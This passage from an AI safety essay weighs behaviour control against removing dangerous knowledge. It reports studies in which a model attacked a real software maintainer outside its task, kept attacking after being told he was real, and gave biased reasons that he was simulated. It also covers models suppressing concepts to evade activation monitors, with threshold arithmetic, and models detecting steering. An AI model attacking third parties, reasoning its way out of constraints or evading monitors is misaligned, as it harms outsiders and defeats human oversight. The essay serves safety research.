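During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so the attack might have come from a false belief. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary and works from that. The researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added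 up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model what an attack would do.

With about four factual clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and lay outside its task. But it kept attacking (or preparing to attack) as often as before, and it did so in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

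One objection is that answering a question and carrying out a task are different computations. The question draws the model's attention to the maintainer's interests, which it may never have considered during the attack. Across the models tested, only 11 to 57% of attack runs included explicit reasoning about harm. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5 weighed the harm and went ahead anyway. But the summary contained enough information for the right answer, and that information didn't govern the model's actions, which is all the first premise requires.

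The size of the gap between models' answers and their conduct also depends on the question. Six of seven models often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only three Anthropic models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap.

Conduct may also influence belief, which is a bigger problem for the argument. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for its answer. For example, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, but human programmers who use Claude to write code commonly include one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that training favored models that reach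 whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, although they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect. If they are right, the push to finish the task helps shape the model's beliefs about its situation, so control doesn't just select from a fixed store of beliefs.

The first premise is also easy to overinterpret. In a second experiment with 100 simulated hacking challenges, Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also classified the reasons for stopping before that point that appeared in the models' written reasoning.

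| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

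GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. In one run, even Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't get an email address or open an account. What a model knows how to do limits its possible actions but doesn't determine which of them it takes. So the first premise is true, but it doesn't settle whether removing knowledge is worthwhile.

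### When knowledge is worth keeping

The second premise is most plausible in computer security. In the same month as the incident, UK AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to search the institute's research platform for security mistakes. Finding a mistake to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Most steps in the Mythos 5 attack were also ordinary, such as opening accounts, proposing a change to a program and persuading someone to accept it. A developer could not remove these abilities from a model and still sell it as a programming assistant.

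Other knowledge is less evenly balanced. Few people have a legitimate use for detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious, so a general-purpose model could lose them at little cost. A simple inequality shows what the choice depends on. Let b be the value of the good uses of some body of knowledge, h the harm that its bad uses would do if nothing stopped them (beyond what people could do with a search engine), and q the share of this harm that gets past the controls. Keeping the knowledge is worthwhile if

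b > q × h

Suppose that the benefit of keeping the knowledge, b, is 10 and the harm it would do without controls, h, is 100. If the fraction of harm that the controls let through, q, is 2%, the expected harm is 2 and the knowledge is worth keeping. If anyone can switch the controls off, q approaches 1, the expected harm approaches 100, and removing the knowledge is better. If h is 10,000, even controls that stop 99% of the harm leave an expected harm of 100, which is more than the benefit.

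These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure h for an attack that has never happened. But the inequality shows that the second premise alone is not enough to support the conclusion. Dual use is a reason to keep knowledge only if q is small, and how small q can get depends on how well overseers can read and adjust the controls.

### Monitors and models that can change their own readings

The gate heads and the partly separate signals for harm and refusal give the third premise some support, at least in fairly small open models. But a monitor's readings must also stay informative when the model can change them.

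Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, tested this ability in 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion weights. They told each model to copy out a neutral sentence, such as one about a crowded bus, while thinking about bread or while not thinking about it. They used a version of difference-in-means to find a direction for bread, then measured how far the activations lay along it while the model wrote.

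Every model could raise the signal when instructed or hold it at about its usual level, and most could set it fairly reliably to one of four intensities. The researchers then tried several monitors, which received the activations but not the instruction. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of words, and a natural language autoencoder describes it in sentences.

| Monitor | Detection when told to think about the concept | Detection when told not to |
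|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, nine models | Near 100%, except in the two newest architectures | 5–21% |
| Jacobian lens, 13 models | 76–99% in nine models | Under 10% in 11 models |
| Natural language autoencoder, one model | 32% | 0% |

Kowalski and colleagues conclude that models can hide a suppressed concept from all of these monitors, but the results allow a more innocent explanation. Copying a sentence about a bus doesn't require the concept of bread, so a model told not to think about bread may simply not be using the concept, in which case the monitors missed nothing. A model would evade a monitor in the sense that matters for safety only if it kept using a concept while the monitor's score for it stayed low. A second experiment replaced copying with factoring polynomials, which is harder but doesn't require the concept of bread either.

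This distinction matters most for monitors that read control signals. If later layers need a signal to start a behavior, a model that suppresses the signal also suppresses the behavior. This protects against evasion only if the monitor reads the same signal as the later layers. If a behavior has several routes, as refusal seemed to in Frank's experiments, a monitor on one route could show a low reading while another route produced the behavior. Accuracy on test prompts can't reveal this problem, so designers also need to test the monitored signal by intervening on it.

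A model that can set a signal's strength poses a different risk, because it could weaken the signal to evade a monitor. Suppose a monitor's readings on ordinary text average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. A forbidden signal that averages 6 with the same spread crosses that threshold almost every time, but if the model holds the average at 2, the signal crosses it only 37% of the time. If false alarms must stay at 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the weakened signal crosses it only 14% of the time. A company that monitors millions of conversations can tolerate very few false alarms, so a moderate reduction in the signal could be enough to avoid detection in most cases.

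This control is coarse, which helps overseers. No model could confine a change to a particular layer, and the changes were concentrated in the second half of the network. Kowalski and colleagues suggest reading activations at depths that the model can't easily control. That may work for signals that form early enough, such as Minder's coordinate for choosing between prompt and memory, which lies about halfway through Llama. It would work less well for the late refusal signals.

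Choosing which direction to monitor involves a similar trade-off. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's own activations along one direction. They then asked the models to label a new sentence, or to imitate one of the labels, which meant shifting their activations along that direction. The models did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral behavior, and generally worse with directions that accounted for little of the variation in their activations. A monitor's designer would naturally choose directions with a clear meaning, but in these experiments the models could also control those directions best.

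In some of these tests the model wrote its own sentence, so it could shift its activations just by writing about something immoral, which a person reading the text would notice. Ji-An and colleagues also conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their activation space. A monitor could use the rest of that space, but its readings would be harder to explain.

It isn't clear whether the problem is getting worse. Within most model families, newer models scored lower on the benchmark that Kowalski and colleagues built, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and weaker models, scored highest. Yet the scores of two OLMo models rose during training, from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training targeted this ability. Kowalski and colleagues also note that their monitors weren't trained against evasion, that bread is a simpler concept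 than deception, and that newer models may have forms of control the benchmark doesn't measure. They advise developers not to train models against activation monitors, because this could hide the ability instead of removing it.

### Models that detect steering

Overseers also use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a safety test. They suppress the signal for that recognition and see whether the model still behaves well. This assumes the model can't tell that someone has changed its activations.

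Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when a vector had been added and which concept it represented. Training covered 500 concepts, and the test used 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors, named the right concept in 71.2% of cases and never reported a vector that wasn't there. Before training, no model detected more than about 8%. For vectors built by other methods, detection depended on how closely their direction matched that of the training vectors, and it fell to almost nothing for those that pointed elsewhere.

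Detecting the steering didn't help the trained models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than it had before the training. This was partly because strong steering had made the original models produce garbled text, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Detection and resistance therefore seem to be separate abilities. That is reassuring for someone who wants to correct a model by steering it, but less so for someone who wants to test it that way, because a model that can report a steering vector might also behave differently when one is present.

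The study also shows that the mechanism behind a behavior can be hard to find, even when the researchers created the behavior themselves. In Gemma 2 9B, removing attention heads barely affected detection. The added vectors turned gradually toward a shared direction over 13 layers. The third premise holds for signals of this kind, since the shared direction can be read at the end, but there was no small component for an overseer to watch.

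### Safety that depends on one setting

Steering often changes behaviors that nobody meant to change, so the fourth premise is only partly true today. But a perfectly selective edit would be useful to attackers. If adding a vector made a model decline dangerous requests and left its knowledge intact, subtracting the vector would make the model answer those requests with its full knowledge. When control and knowledge are harder to separate, removing the controls tends to damage the model.

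If the knowledge is intact, safety depends entirely on the control staying in place. A developer can lose that control without any attack. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained it to detect steering, and with 23% afterward, even when it wasn't being steered. This happened even though nothing in the training was about harmful requests and the researchers had mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

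Overseers also sometimes remove controls on purpose. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity to measure what the model would attempt without them. This is sensible in a simulation, but the safeguards were also off in the July incident, which involved the real internet.

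A defender of the argument can reply that every safeguard fails if someone removes it, and that locks are useful even though locksmiths can open them. A company can keep the weights secret, retest the controls after every round of training and use several controls at once. This reply is fair where one organization holds the weights, but it has no force once anyone can download them. The fourth premise, that people can change control without damaging knowledge, is also not enough to support the conclusion, because safe oversight requires that the wrong people can't reverse the change.

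### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

People can often recover knowledge that a developer has suppressed after training. This is the main reason to act before the model learns the material.

The simplest method is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They attacked the models by training them further on such material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

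The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool, because filtering removes knowledge a model could recall but not its ability to read and reason. A patient person with the right documents could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge.

Filters also make mistakes. If a million documents cover a dangerous topic and the filter misses 1% of them, the model still trains on 10,000. Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to make such mistakes less costly in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They set aside some of the model's weights, θ_d, for the dangerous topic and used the rest, θ_g, for everything else. When a training document carries a dangerous label, only the dedicated weights change:

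θ_d ← θ_d − η ∂L/∂θ_d, while θ_g stays the same

Here L is the loss and η is the size of the training step. After training, the developer sets θ_d to zero. Once the dedicated weights handle a topic, documents on that topic that were missed in labeling seem to affect mainly these weights too, so deleting these weights also removes much of what the model learned from those documents.

Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from small models trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Relearning the removed material took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method, which tries to make a finished model forget. This is separation by training, as defined earlier, except that the developers impose the separation instead of hoping to find it. Removing all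 of biology is a crude test, because a real developer would want to remove a small part of virology and keep the rest, which uses mostly the same vocabulary.

In October 2026, UK AISI reported that data filtering in open protein models was "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". This is less encouraging than O'Brien's result. The difference may be because these models work with proteins instead of ordinary text, or because of how easily an attacker can obtain the missing data. Filtering can't prevent a model from learning that data later; it can only make an attacker supply it, which is a serious obstacle if the data is rare but a minor one if it is in a public database.

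Another disadvantage of filtering is that a developer has to decide what to remove before training begins. Correcting a mistake can mean training again from the start, whereas changing a steering vector takes minutes. With dedicated weights, the developer can make part of the decision after training, by keeping two versions of the model and giving the complete one only to users with a legitimate need.

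### Misuse through a company's service

The case for control is strongest when a model runs on a company's own computers and outsiders can send it text but can't reach its weights or activations. The company can adjust refusals for different users, respond to a new jailbreak without retraining the whole model, and watch activations as the model writes. Kowalski and colleagues note that leading developers already use activation probes as safeguards.

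Removing knowledge fits this situation less well because it denies that knowledge to vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. It still makes sense when h is so large that even a rare jailbreak would be intolerable.

The two targets also compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) assumes that every safety technique can fail and examines whether different techniques fail under the same conditions. Suppose an attacker gets past a model's refusals in 10% of attempts, and the filtered model still knows enough to help in 10% of cases. If the two failures are independent, 1% of attempts succeed. If they always occur together, 10% succeed, and the second safeguard has added nothing.

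When a company runs the model as a service, refusal and training-data filtering seem to fail fairly independently. A jailbreak can defeat refusal, but it can't make a model recall what it never learned. Pasting a dangerous document into the prompt gets around the filtering, but the request still has to get past refusal and any monitors the company runs.

### Models with public weights

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can subtract the refusal direction, train the model further or run it without a monitor. Control then protects mainly against careless users, and q is close to 1 for a determined attacker with modest skills. For protection to last, the model has to have never learned the dangerous knowledge.

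The two safeguards are much less independent here. Training a model on dangerous documents can restore the missing knowledge and weaken its refusals at the same time, so one attack may defeat both. O'Brien's results suggest that this attack can require a lot of training for biology knowledge in language models. Filtering is less promising for computer security, since it would have to remove skills that programmers want.

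Open models also limit what a company can achieve by controlling its own. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even if a company leaves a skill in its model and controls that model indefinitely, attackers will have to wait only months for an open model of similar ability.

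### A model that itself acts badly

In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger without being asked to. Filtering could hardly have prevented this, because the attack relied on many of the same hacking skills as the assigned task. A developer might instead filter out information about monitors and tests to make them harder for a model to evade, but a model can also learn about its surroundings while it works. In a separate experiment, UK AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it.

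Control is therefore the more natural target, and reading it from activations is attractive because the model's written reasoning can mislead. Anthropic reviewed four similar incidents in which its models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's monitor would probably have missed one involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A probe for recognition of harm might also have missed it, since a model that treats its target as simulated may not represent the attack as harmful. An internal signal that the model is persisting with a plan despite contrary evidence would be more useful, but AISI's experiments couldn't identify one because they measured only text and actions.

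UK AISI's first response focused on the testing setup rather than on the model's behavior control or stored knowledge. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and changes to test design. Blocking a connection works regardless of what the model knows or what controls its behavior. Such limits are harder to apply to models that people use for browsing the web and running programs.

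Access to control signals could also help to determine whether the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 are safer or just better at spotting tests, which Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell from behavior alone. These models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognize the exercise as a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's attacks may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated.

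Researchers could investigate this by steering a newer model to suppress its recognition of the test. If the attacks returned, the improvement would have depended on that recognition. If they didn't return, and the steering vector had done no general damage, that would be better evidence that what selects the model's behavior had really changed. The result would be hard to interpret if the model had learned to detect steering, because the vector itself would reveal the test.
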